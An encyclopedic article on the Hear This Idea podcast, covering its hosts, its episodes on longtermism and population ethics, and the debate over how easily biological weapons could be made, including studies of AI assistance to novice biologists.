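# Hear This Idea: the podcast's episodes on longtermism, existential risk and space governance

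## The podcast, its hosts and its episodes on the long-term future

*Hear This Idea* is an interview podcast by Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, two friends who started it as undergraduates at the University of Cambridge. Between January 2020 and November 2025 they released 84 numbered episodes, most of them one- to two-hour conversations with researchers about their work. The early guests were largely economists and philosophers from Cambridge. Later guests more often worked on questions about humanity's long-term future, such as how much weight to give people who do not yet exist, what could end or wreck civilisation, and what might happen if people settle beyond Earth.

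The episodes assume that listeners know a few terms. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Its members work on global poverty, farmed animals and large-scale catastrophes, and the podcast has had guests from all three fields. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many effective altruists do not hold this view, and someone can give a tenth of their income to malaria charities without having an opinion about the distant future.

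An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Billions of people could survive the second kind of outcome, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which the economist Bryan Caplan discussed on the show in 2021. Population ethics is the branch of ethics that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Everyday moral questions are mostly about who gains and who loses within a given population. Extinction is different because much of the loss would be the lives of people who would otherwise have been born.

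### Launch and format

Sources disagree about when the podcast began. The *Hear This Idea* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, puts the launch in December 2019 and dates the hosts' introductory announcement to 2 December. The podcast's feed, the file from which apps load the episodes, dates that announcement and the first four interviews to 25 January 2020, all within five minutes of each other, apparently because they were uploaded as a batch. The forum also gives earlier dates than the feed for several later episodes, including Caplan's, where the gap is more than two weeks. The dates below are the feed's.

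In their announcement, Moorhouse and Righetti promised "new thinking from the University of Cambridge and beyond". They expected to talk mainly to social scientists and philosophers, because they studied those subjects themselves. Their sample topics already included the ethics of future people, along with addiction, self-deception and the Industrial Revolution.

Each interview comes with a write-up on the podcast's website, with links and further reading. In spring 2021 the hosts still described the write-up as "not a transcript!", but by August 2022 they also offered full transcripts. The interviews also got longer. An early one, with the economist Diane Coyle on digital monopolies, lasts 28 minutes, and the longest numbered episode, on nuclear war, lasts three hours and 41 minutes. Before some of the bigger interviews, including those with the philosopher Peter Singer and the economist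 Jeffrey Sachs, the hosts asked readers of the EA Forum to suggest questions.

The podcast released 20 episodes in 2020, 19 in 2021, 18 in 2022 and 17 in 2023, but only eight in 2024 and two in 2025. After an interview in March 2025, it released no episodes for more than seven months. When it returned on 1 November with an episode featuring the economist Dean Spears, Moorhouse and Righetti told listeners to expect new episodes "less frequently from now". As of April 2026, Spears's episode, number 84, was still the latest.

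### The hosts

Moorhouse earned a degree in philosophy and Righetti earned one in economics. Both then became research scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on existential risk and the far future, according to *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*, a joint biography from the Cambridge journal CJLPA. Moorhouse assisted the philosopher Toby Ord there and later moved to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. He is now a researcher at the research group Forethought, where he has written with the philosopher William MacAskill about preparing for very rapid progress in AI, according to the list of articles on Forethought's *Fin Moorhouse* page. Moorhouse mentions a second interview podcast, *ForeCast*, in his online profile.

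After Oxford, Righetti worked in AI policy and grantmaking, at the UK government's Office for AI and the funder Open Philanthropy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists him on its *Luca Righetti* page as a Senior Research Fellow leading a team that investigates national security risks from advanced AI. His publications there include work on whether language models help novices with biology and on how AI might affect the risk of bioterrorism, subjects close to those that several of the podcast's guests cover. MATS, a research training programme, says on its *Luca Righetti* mentor page that he also works with METR, which tests AI systems, and with the Forecasting Research Institute.

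The Hear This Idea homepage still lists the hosts' former employers, Open Philanthropy for Righetti and Longview for Moorhouse. In a footnote, the hosts describe the show as "an entirely personal project" with no tie to their employers.

The hosts and guests belong to the same small community. Five of the guests on extinction, biology and the far future (Thomas Moynihan, Anders Sandberg, Jonas Sandbrink, Janvi Ahuja and Joshua Monrad) had posts or affiliations at the Future of Humanity Institute when they appeared. Carl Robichaud, the guest on nuclear war, worked at Longview, and Guive Assadi, who spoke about who or what will steer the far future, worked at GovAI. The hosts mentioned when introducing another guest, the researcher Michael Aird, that they knew him from the institute. These ties make a hostile interview less likely, though they don't make the interviews worthless. The hosts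 had evidently thought about this. When Moorhouse and Righetti recorded a special for their fiftieth episode in July 2022, they discussed, among other topics, whether to argue with guests more.

### How the subjects changed

Guests in 2020 included the Cambridge economists Victoria Bateman on the Industrial Revolution, Toke Aidt on corruption and Sriya Iyer on the economics of religion. The fourth guest was a fellow undergraduate who had written a dissertation on gym membership. Some early episodes did discuss future people. The third, with the economist Vasileios Kotsidis, dealt partly with the repugnant conclusion, a puzzle in population ethics about whether a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. In September S. J. Beard, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, discussed the same puzzle and climate change as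 a possible cause of civilisational collapse. The podcast then spent four episodes in a row on animals, starting with Singer.

In a March 2021 episode on human extinction, Moynihan, a historian of ideas, described how people first came to think of it as possible. A week later the hosts released a bonus recording with Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani of the podcast *Increments*, who had invited them to discuss longtermism. The hosts say the four spent it trying to work out where and why they disagreed. Such open argument is rare on the podcast. During the rest of the year, the legal scholar Christoph Winter spoke about how law might protect future generations and Ben Todd about what longtermism is, but three consecutive episodes covered nuclear power, clean-air campaigning and the falling cost of solar panels.

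Biosecurity, the effort to protect people from dangerous organisms, natural or man-made, was the main subject in the middle of 2022, with four of the eight numbered episodes from June to October. Their topics ranged from sequencing technology that could detect a new pathogen early to research that some biologists think is too dangerous to do at all. Earlier that year, the podcast ran an interview on feeding the world after a nuclear war and another with Lord Bird, a member of the House of Lords, on a bill to make British governments take account of future generations.

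By January 2023, the podcast had shifted its focus from economic history, the subject of episode 1 three years earlier, towards effective altruism. That month, the hosts released a four-hour conversation with Damon Binder, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on economic history and the future of physics. They made it a bonus episode, explaining that it was less focused than usual on topics in effective altruism.

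On 24 February 2023 Moorhouse and Righetti released a reading, two hours and 40 minutes long, of *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an article Benjamin Hilton had written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. They explained that they were planning a run of episodes on AI over the following months and wanted listeners to have an introduction to the dangers first, and that they did not expect to produce a better one than Hilton's. The series itself began in March with the historian Chris Miller on the semiconductor industry (#59) and Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch, on trends in machine learning (#60).

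In the notes to Sevilla's episode, the hosts split the worry into two claims: that AI is likely to become powerful enough to transform the world within the lifetimes of people now alive, and that such AI could bring catastrophe unless people introduce it very carefully. Sevilla came on to discuss the first. Because the hosts started from Hilton's article, listeners heard the case for alarm well before anyone examined it. In May and June, Ben Garfinkel of GovAI discussed how the older arguments had held up, and Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, went through reasons to doubt them.

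The podcast still covered other subjects later in 2023, when Sandberg, Assadi and two guests on biological threats appeared. But four of the eight episodes in 2024 were about AI or digital minds, and none was mainly about pandemics, nuclear war or space. When the podcast returned from its break in November 2025, its subject was population, Spears's field.

### The main episodes on the long-term future

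The questions in this table paraphrase the titles and show notes.

| No. | Guest | Date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | S. J. Beard | 30 Sep 2020 | What do we owe future people, and could climate change bring down civilisation? |
| 26 | Thomas Moynihan | 22 Mar 2021 | How did humanity discover that it could go extinct? |
| Bonus | Ben Chugg, Vaden Masrani | 29 Mar 2021 | Where do supporters and doubters of longtermism part ways? |
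| 34 | Anders Sandberg | 2 Aug 2021 | If the universe is so big, where are the aliens? |
| 35 | Ben Todd | 23 Aug 2021 | Is longtermism a research project or a social movement? |
| 40 | Mike Hinge | 7 Jan 2022 | How could the world eat if a nuclear war blocked out the sun? |
| 49 | Ajay Karpur | 15 Jun 2022 | What would cheap, widespread genetic sequencing do against pandemics? |
| 51 | Kevin Esvelt, Jonas Sandbrink | 13 Aug 2022 | Which biological research is too risky? |
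| 53 | Tessa Alexanian, Janvi Ahuja | 21 Sep 2022 | Can synthetic biologists build a culture of responsibility? |
| 55 | Jassi Pannu, Joshua Monrad | 30 Oct 2022 | How does preparing for the very worst pandemics differ from ordinary preparedness? |
| 58 | Carl Robichaud | 16 Feb 2023 | What would make nuclear war less likely? |
| 62 | Anders Sandberg | 20 Apr 2023 | Is diversity valuable in itself in a very large future? |
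| 67 | Guive Assadi | 18 Jul 2023 | Will humanity choose its future, or will competition settle it? |
| 72 | Richard Bruns | 4 Nov 2023 | How much pandemic risk would cleaner indoor air remove? |
| 74 | Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | 19 Dec 2023 | Why do people believe that biological weapons are easy to make? |
| 84 | Dean Spears | 1 Nov 2025 | Is a future with more people a better one? |

No episode in the feed, numbered or bonus, is about space governance, which means the treaties, laws, norms and institutions that regulate what states and companies do in space. The subject comes up only indirectly. Sandberg's first interview starts from the apparent emptiness of the universe, and Assadi's includes space settlement as one of the pressures that could push the world toward an outcome nobody wanted.

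The gap is a little odd, because one of the hosts, Fin Moorhouse, has worked on space governance. According to Longview's *Fin Moorhouse* page, he has done "foundational research on the governance of outer space" and policy work at the United Nations. On the *Fin Moorhouse* page of Roots of Progress, an institute that promotes the study of human progress, he writes that he has researched "existential risks, space governance, and pandemics". He and Righetti have recorded interviews on existential risks and pandemics.

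## Whether future people count, and how much

The podcast's guests on extinction mostly assume that it would be a great loss if billions of possible people never existed. Two early guests examined that assumption. Vasileios Kotsidis, an economist at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, spoke in January 2020 about formal models of rational choice and what happens when philosophers apply them to populations. S. J. Beard, who had written a doctoral thesis on population ethics, discussed the subject that September. Both started from the work of Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* created modern population ethics.

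### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit asked his readers to choose between imaginary populations. In the version Moorhouse gives in Hear This Idea's *Vasileios Kotsidis on Rational Choice Theory and the Repugnant Conclusion*, population A has a billion very happy people. Population A+ has the same billion people, just as happy, plus another billion who are a little less happy. Almost everybody prefers A+, because it only adds good lives. In population B, all two billion are equally happy, and the second group has gained more than the first has lost. For example, if the first group in A+ has a wellbeing of 80, the second has 60, and everyone in B has 72, then the first group loses 8 points and the second gains 12. B has more wellbeing than A+ and a more equal distribution, so most people prefer B again.

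If B is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then B ought to be better than A. Economists call this property transitivity and defend it on practical grounds. Someone who prefers chocolate to apples, apples to pears and pears to chocolate would pay a little for each swap, and could end up poorer with the same chocolate they started with. But given transitivity, the same steps lead from B to C, which has twice as many people who are slightly less happy, and eventually to Z, a vast population whose lives are only just better than not existing. Parfit called such a life "muzak and potatoes". The Routledge encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2019) quotes his original claim that for any population of at least ten billion very happy people, some much larger population of this kind would be better.

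The total view, which ranks populations by their total wellbeing, leads to this result. A population of 10 billion people at wellbeing 80 has a total of 800 billion, while one of 1 trillion people at wellbeing 1 has a total of 1,000 billion. On the total view, the second population is therefore better, even though its members' lives are barely tolerable. On the average view, which ranks populations by their mean wellbeing, the first is better because its mean is 80 rather than 1.

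The average view has worse problems, though. If a world has one inhabitant, in agony at −100, adding a billion people at −99 raises the average by almost a full point, so on the average view the world has improved. In Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the hosts call this "about as wrong as an ethical theory can get". Giving up utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid the conclusion that Z is better than A, because the steps from A to Z need only three assumptions: that adding good lives is an improvement, that a more equal distribution is at least as good when the total is no smaller, and that "better than" is transitive.

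Kotsidis mentioned the philosopher Larry Temkin, who questions the third assumption. He also suggested that someone might judge Z not worse than A without judging it better. Moorhouse accepts the conclusion. He thinks people may picture the wrong thing when imagining a life barely worth living, and that such a life might not be very different from a typical privileged life today. Righetti reversed the choice and suggested that the inhabitants of Z could reasonably object to a move to A, since most of them would not exist there. Moorhouse's suggestion makes Z easier to accept, but if a comfortable modern life is only just above zero, a great many actual lives must be below zero.

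Neither guest expected anyone to find a satisfactory theory. Kotsidis thought one might exist but that nobody would ever know it. Beard warned listeners that any theory they had in mind would have "really bad implications", and cited the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who concluded after 400 pages of formal argument that the only way out was to give up on objective ethical truths.

### The non-identity problem

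Some philosophers reject the argument's first step because they hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The people in A gain nothing when the extra people in A+ come to exist, and the extra people are not worse off in A, because they don't exist there. On this person-affecting view, adding happy people does not make an outcome better, so the argument does not lead to Z.

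Parfit's non-identity problem is the main objection to the person-affecting view. In the example from Beard's episode, a community can either conserve its fish, timber and metals or use them up. If it uses them up, people alive now live slightly better, while people in later centuries live much worse, though their lives are still worth living. The choice also changes who those later people are. A child conceived at a slightly different moment would come from a different sperm and be a different person, and a decision this large changes when people throughout the community conceive. Eventually everyone alive owes their existence to the policy. Conservation would not have made the people in the depleted world better off, because they would never have lived. The person-affecting view therefore implies that depletion is no worse than conservation, which nearly everybody rejects.

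Extinction raises the same difficulty. It would be bad for the people it killed, but the people it prevented would never exist to be worse off. Late in life Parfit came to think that he had dismissed person-affecting views too quickly, and Beard says Parfit sent off a proposed solution less than eight hours before he died. Parfit granted that existing cannot be *better for* someone than not existing, since someone who never exists cannot be compared. But a good life is still *good for* the person who has it, and nothing is good for a person who never exists, so existing is "more good" for the person who has that life. Beard called the solution brilliant but admitted that the vast majority of people think it makes no sense. Beard and the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek have argued that it lets person-affecting theories explain why extinction would be wrong.

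If the repair works, it also makes the view less appealing. Once existence with a good life counts as more good for the extra people in A+, A+ is better than A, which restores the first step towards Z.

### How extinction became thinkable

Thomas Moynihan, who wrote *X-Risk* on the history of ideas about human extinction, told the hosts that he had found hundreds of books about apocalypse but none about the history of extinction. Earlier thinkers had many ideas about the end of the world, but not the idea that everything of value might end permanently, for no reason, while the universe continued.

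Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* gives several reasons for this. Aristotle believed that people had developed and lost every art and science infinitely many times, so whatever perished would return. Augustine thought that particular things could become more or less good, but that an unchanging God governed the whole. Others assumed that minds filled the universe. Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants. If he was right, the end of humanity would be a local loss. Even Judgement Day differed from extinction, because God would bring it about for a purpose and conscious life would continue in an afterlife.

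Fossils were one of the first serious challenges to this picture. Medieval scholars had taken them for rocks that happened to look like animals. Once naturalists accepted that fossils were the remains of organisms, they had to explain the ones that matched no known species. John Ray suggested that these animals were still alive somewhere unexplored, and opinion shifted only slowly towards extinction as the explanation. Meanwhile, geologists showed that the Earth had existed long before people, and Charles Darwin placed humans among the other animals, most of whose species had already died out.

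Probability mattered too. Gerolamo Cardano wrote the first systematic treatment in the sixteenth century, for games of chance, where players can count repeated trials. Thomas Bayes's essay of 1763 gave later researchers a way to reason about events with few or no precedents. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000. These figures are his degrees of belief, since nobody could have measured them.

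People could still take comfort in the thought that another species might evolve to take humanity's place, or that other civilisations might carry on. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution ran again it would probably not produce minds like ours, and wrote that *Homo sapiens* is "an entity, not a tendency". The physicist Enrico Fermi cast doubt on the existence of other civilisations in 1950 when he asked over lunch where all the aliens were, and decades of listening for their signals have found none. By 1950 physicists had also built nuclear weapons, which meant that humanity might destroy itself.

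Moorhouse, posting on the EA Forum as finm, called this one of his favourite interviews and said that effective altruists underrate the history of ideas. The history is an answer to critics who regard worry about extinction as either a passing fad or ancient wisdom restated. But it is weak evidence about how likely extinction is, and it is no evidence about how much the loss of future people would matter.

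### The case for longtermism

The hosts' argument for prioritizing the long-term future begins with another of Parfit's thought experiments. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and all later generations would depend on them.

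To suggest how much is at stake, the hosts borrow an estimate from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. It assumes that humanity has at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of then lasting 100 trillion years, presumably by settling space. Multiplying the two chances by 100 trillion gives an expected future of 10 billion years, which the hosts call conservative. But the whole estimate depends on an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a much lower probability would make it much smaller. The argument also requires future lives to be good, and the hosts support this by citing falling child mortality, the spread of democracy and technologies that might reduce suffering.

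They also give three reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on this sum. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, betray earlier generations who worked for their descendants, and perhaps remove the only intelligent life in the universe. Someone who rejects the total view, or has no opinion about the repugnant conclusion, can accept all three. These reasons support preventing extinction more clearly than they support longtermism in general.

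Ben Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a less numerical case in August 2021. In the episode *Ben Todd on Choosing a Career and Defining Longtermism*, he says he is moved by the thought that countries have pointed "nuclear doomsday machines" at each other, run them on 1960s technology that regularly makes errors, and could destroy everything by accident. If humans are the only intelligent life in the observable universe, their destruction would leave it empty for ever.

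Todd also explained that longtermist projects need not be slow, contrary to a common misunderstanding. Longtermists care about effects that could last for millions of years, but preventing an accidental launch this year would count as a longtermist project, and other things being equal he would rather get the benefits quickly. Preventing a launch would also help people alive today, so longtermists and sceptics may want the same thing in cases like this.

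### Two critics from *Increments* and one from Microsoft

Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani had already put their objections in writing before the March 2021 recording. In *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Masrani (2020) attacked a paper by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people comparing options can often ignore the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years, except to break ties, which is a much stronger claim than Todd's.

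Their example is Shivani, an imaginary donor with $10,000. They assume that a quadrillion people are still to come, and that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.001%. Shivani's gift is 1/100,000 of that sum, so it would cut the chance by one in ten billion. With a quadrillion lives at stake, that is equivalent to saving 100,000 people. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for about $3,500, so the same gift would save about three people there.

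Masrani objects that the two results don't belong in the same comparison. Researchers got the malaria figure by collecting data, while Greaves and MacAskill assumed the other numbers. The result depends almost entirely on those assumptions. If the AI money were 10,000 times less effective than they assume, Shivani would still save ten people with it, more than three times as many as with malaria nets. Masrani fears that donors could use this reasoning to justify defunding any charity.

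His more technical objection is that the expected size of the future is undefined. He argues that there are infinitely many possible futures, and that nobody can say what proportion of an infinite set ends in catastrophe. He pictures an endless row of alternating black and white balls. Half seem to be black, but the same balls can be rearranged so that two out of every three are black.

Freitas-Groff (2020), in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, replied that this point was "off-base", while agreeing with Masrani that longtermists should avoid utopianism. Freitas-Groff seems to be right about the mathematics. The problem with the balls arises because Masrani tries to count them all equally. A forecaster can instead give the first possible future a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1 in any order. An expected value then exists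 as long as the sizes of the futures don't grow too fast. Masrani accepts that mathematicians handle infinite sets this way when they have a suitable measure, but he thinks nobody has one for possible futures. The dispute then returns to his first objection, about where the numbers come from, which is much harder to answer.

Masrani also objects that strong longtermism would let people neglect each other for a thousand years, and then for the next thousand, because "the future never arrives". Greaves and MacAskill have a partial defence. In their abstract, which appears in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, they present the thesis as a claim about which outcomes are best, and say only that a matching claim about what people ought to do "plausibly follows". They also say that their case holds under many changes in population ethics and decision theory. The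 hosts can answer more simply that they call the long-term future a central priority and don't tell anyone to ignore the next thousand years.

Chugg made a related complaint in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, an essay that builds on Masrani's. As the title suggests, he thinks that no evidence could refute strong longtermism and that the view gets in the way of moral progress. The case for longtermism is stronger where it depends on intermediate claims that people can check, such as whether a reform makes an accidental launch less likely, than where it depends on forecasts about the year one million, which nobody can check. Chugg and Masrani returned to the subject in Increments' *Longtermism Revisited* (2022), after MacAskill published a book on it. They liked some of the book's ideas but still questioned whether anyone could act on longtermism.

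In Hear This Idea's March 2022 episode *Glen Weyl on Pluralism, Radical Markets, and Social Technology*, Weyl, a political economist at Microsoft, argues that since the late eighteenth century technology has advanced faster than the institutions that govern it, and that people may end up ruled by their machines. He accuses people with an engineering mindset of treating social change as either inevitable or impossible, when it takes careful work. The episode also discusses why longtermism should produce more new ideas.

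Weyl's own inventions are examples of what he has in mind. In quadratic voting, people spend credits on the issues they care about, and each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last, so one vote costs one credit and three cost nine in total. Quadratic funding applies the same principle to public money, and Weyl and the hosts discussed extending it to future generations. Weyl disagrees with longtermists mainly about method, and a person can share all his worries and still think that future people count as much as anyone.

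Moorhouse suggested that the pioneers of personal computing may just have arrived when there were many easy discoveries to make, which others would have made soon enough. Weyl answered that this was the attitude he was criticising. In the introduction, Moorhouse called Weyl a smart sceptic, said that some of his points had resonated more than others, and described himself as "at best agnostic" about AI ending the world as we know it this century. The hosts linked to Weyl's essay *Why I am not a technocrat* and to a rebuttal by the blogger Scott Alexander.

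### Dean Spears and the case for more people

In 2021 the hosts asked Bryan Caplan whether longtermists should care more about having children. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas at Austin, discussed that subject for a whole episode in November 2025, a few months after he and the economist Michael Geruso published *After the Spike*. The title refers to the world's population, which has risen sharply over the past two centuries and which they expect to fall almost as steeply.

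The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. If every two adults then have 1.6 children on average, each generation will be four-fifths the size of the one before. After three generations, it will be about half the original size, and after ten, about a tenth. The decline will continue unless people begin to have more children.

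Spears and Geruso think this would be a loss, and they want the population to level off instead. Their practical argument is that people make discoveries and share costs, so everyone benefits from living alongside many others. They also argue that a good life is worth having, and that a world with more good lives is better. This second argument is the step from A to A+, which someone with a person-affecting view will reject, and others will ask whether it leads to Z.

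Spears has a reply to that second worry. In *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021), he and the philosopher Mark Budolfson argue that every plausible theory has some version of the problem, including theories that philosophers designed to avoid it. The average view is one example. Suppose a trillion people already exist at wellbeing −10 and nothing can help them. Adding 10 billion people at 80 raises the average to about −9.1, but adding a trillion people at 1 raises it to −4.5, so the average view also favours the barely tolerable lives. If every plausible theory has this problem, the repugnant conclusion is a poor reason to reject the total view in particular. It doesn't follow that the total view is true, and levelling off at several billion people would be nowhere near Z anyway.

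The environmental objection is more immediate. In *The Environmental Impact of Overpopulation*, a Population Balance interview, the ethicist Trevor Hedberg says there is a moral imperative to reduce the population so that people and other species suffer less. He doesn't think having children is always wrong, and he wants policies that respect people's rights. Spears and Geruso answer that depopulation would come too late to help with climate change, since countries have to cut emissions decades before the population peaks. This is convincing about carbon, but less so about wildlife and land, where a smaller population could still make a difference after 2100. Another common objection is that campaigns for more births put pressure on women. Spears and Geruso oppose coercion and want societies to make raising children easier, although no country has yet shown a reliable way to raise low birth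 rates back to two children per woman.

### Legal protection

Three guests discussed whether the law could protect people who cannot vote or sue because they do not exist yet. The legal scholar Christoph Winter had helped survey more than 500 legal academics around the world, most of whom wanted much stronger protection for future generations than they thought the law provided. He and the hosts discussed how constitutions could help, as well as laws against creating a risk. According to Moorhouse and Righetti, Sam Hilton, who coordinated a cross-party parliamentary group on future generations, and Lord Bird, its co-chair, discussed the UK Future Generations Bill in spring 2022. Lord Bird's episode came out on 6 April, and the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended later that month.

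## Pandemics, biological weapons and nuclear war

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, disagree about how easily someone could cause a pandemic on purpose. In August 2022 Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral student at Oxford, told Moorhouse that well-meant research was making it easier. In December 2023 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Righetti that American officials had been exaggerating how easy it is to make biological weapons since the 1980s. They never debated each other on the show, but their views lead to different policies against global catastrophic biological risks, which are natural or man-made biological events severe enough to threaten civilisation worldwide.

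### The case for holding some research back

Some virologists collect viruses from wild animals and test which ones could spread among people. They hope to keep those viruses from reaching humans, or to have treatments ready. But to persuade anyone to act, they have to publish the viruses' genomes and their evidence that the viruses are dangerous. In Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, Esvelt says that tens of thousands of people have the laboratory skills to build a virus from that information.

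He then puts rough numbers on the trade-off. Nature probably contains hundreds of viruses that could cause a pandemic, so the chance that any particular one would do so this century is about 1 in 100. Suppose identifying the virus removes this risk completely, but publishing the finding creates a 1% chance each year that someone will release it. That averages about one deliberate pandemic per century, so the research would cause about 100 times as many deaths as it prevented.

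The 1% is a guess, but the yearly chance of misuse would have to fall to 1 in 10,000 for the harm to equal the benefit. Esvelt is also generous about the benefit, since nobody can run a full trial of a vaccine against a virus that has never infected a person.

He and Sandbrink both worry about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Sandbrink adds that researchers in fields such as gene therapy engineer viruses for medical purposes, and that other people could apply some of their methods to dangerous viruses. He wants funders to compare proposals on both risks and benefits, instead of picking the most promising and then checking for danger. If two approaches to a therapy look equally good, he thinks they should fund the safer one.

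Sandbrink's proposal is an example of differential technological development, which means delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Esvelt's version is "Delay, detect, defend". Jason Crawford, the founder of Roots of Progress, argued on the podcast in 2022 that progress and safety need not conflict, because greater safety is one result of progress. He and Sandbrink could disagree about particular experiments, but people can support a policy about which technologies should come first without opposing technology in general.

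Esvelt has two main proposals for delay. The first is a treaty banning the small set of experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic. The second is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy from specialist companies. In 2022 most of the big suppliers already checked orders voluntarily, but they had to pay biologists to review false alarms, and other companies checked nothing. Esvelt helped found SecureDNA, a free automated system that uses cryptography to keep customers' orders private. He expects delay to fail in the end ("we will eventually lose"), but wants it to gain time for better defences.

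Governments have since moved some way towards Esvelt's position. In 2023 the US Agency for International Development closed DEEP VZN, a large virus-hunting programme that he had criticised. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.

### The case that biological weapons are hard to make

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people misjudge biological weapons because they reason from nuclear ones. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to get. Biological materials and equipment have many civilian uses and are easier to buy, so officials concluded the weapons must be easy to make. With a colleague, she interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes, and came to believe that the real obstacle was knowledge.

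Much of that knowledge is tacit, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Her best example in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* comes from physics. Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire so good that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Cold War, one of them visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method. The sapphire hung from a greased thread, and the Soviets greased theirs with oil from their own skin. Even after watching this, the British took about a year to match the results.

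Biological work is also difficult because living material varies. A Belgian researcher spent a year mastering one routine technique in a New York laboratory but then couldn't repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different.

The history of weapons programmes is consistent with this. Veterans of the American programme told her they had needed about two decades to understand their agents properly. The Soviet institute Vector recruited leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists to train them, but still needed five years. When one Soviet institute sent another a sample and 400 pages of instructions, the second failed for two years, then took three more to succeed with help from the original developers. In her view, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded in developing such weapons, and only to a limited extent.

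The measures that hide secret programmes also stop the people in them from learning. Managers divide the work so that few people know what the others are doing, and they promote those they trust. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. In Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, nobody had the relevant expertise.

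When she asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, he said that of course they could. She asked him to describe how, and at each stage he thought of something else they would need to know. By the end he had changed his mind. American veterans responded in much the same way.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. She supported this policy at first, but later found that in some institutes the important knowledge belonged to whole teams, so keeping the teams together also preserved their ability to make weapons.

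Righetti raised the worry that the next group to try might be better run, since those who have tried so far were mostly dictators and cultists, who tend to be bad managers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about secrecy partly answers this, because even a good manager would have to hide the work. But she has only a handful of cases, and most involve people who started with little relevant knowledge. Esvelt is more worried about trained biologists acting alone. "Most of my students can make viruses", he says. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that such people would learn faster, but she thinks they might still need years and that skill with one organism transfers poorly to another.

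Her evidence is therefore strongest against the fear that an amateur could follow instructions from the internet. It is weaker against Esvelt's calculation, which the practical obstacles would overturn only if they made misuse more than 100 times less likely than he assumes. There are too few historical cases to tell whether they do.

### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

In 2023 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that AI would make much difference. George Mason University (2024) summarises her as arguing that new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. She mentioned a company whose software had proposed tens of thousands of potential chemical weapons. The company had made none of them, and most ideas in drug development fail before they become a finished product. Libya once bought uranium enrichment equipment and left it in its crates because nobody there knew how to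 use it.

Righetti asked her about an AI assistant that could look at a researcher's cells and say whether they were healthy. She didn't think a machine could capture that sort of knowledge.

Newer evidence suggests it can capture some of it. Götting and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, wrote questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22% of questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices questions they could answer at a computer. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without.

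*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which Righetti co-authored, reports a different result for practical work. In this randomised trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, half with language models and the internet and half with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

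So Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was largely right about the AI of mid-2025, because good answers did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. But the range is also consistent with a substantial effect, and companies have released much stronger models since the trial. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, the group that worries Esvelt.

### Detecting a new pathogen

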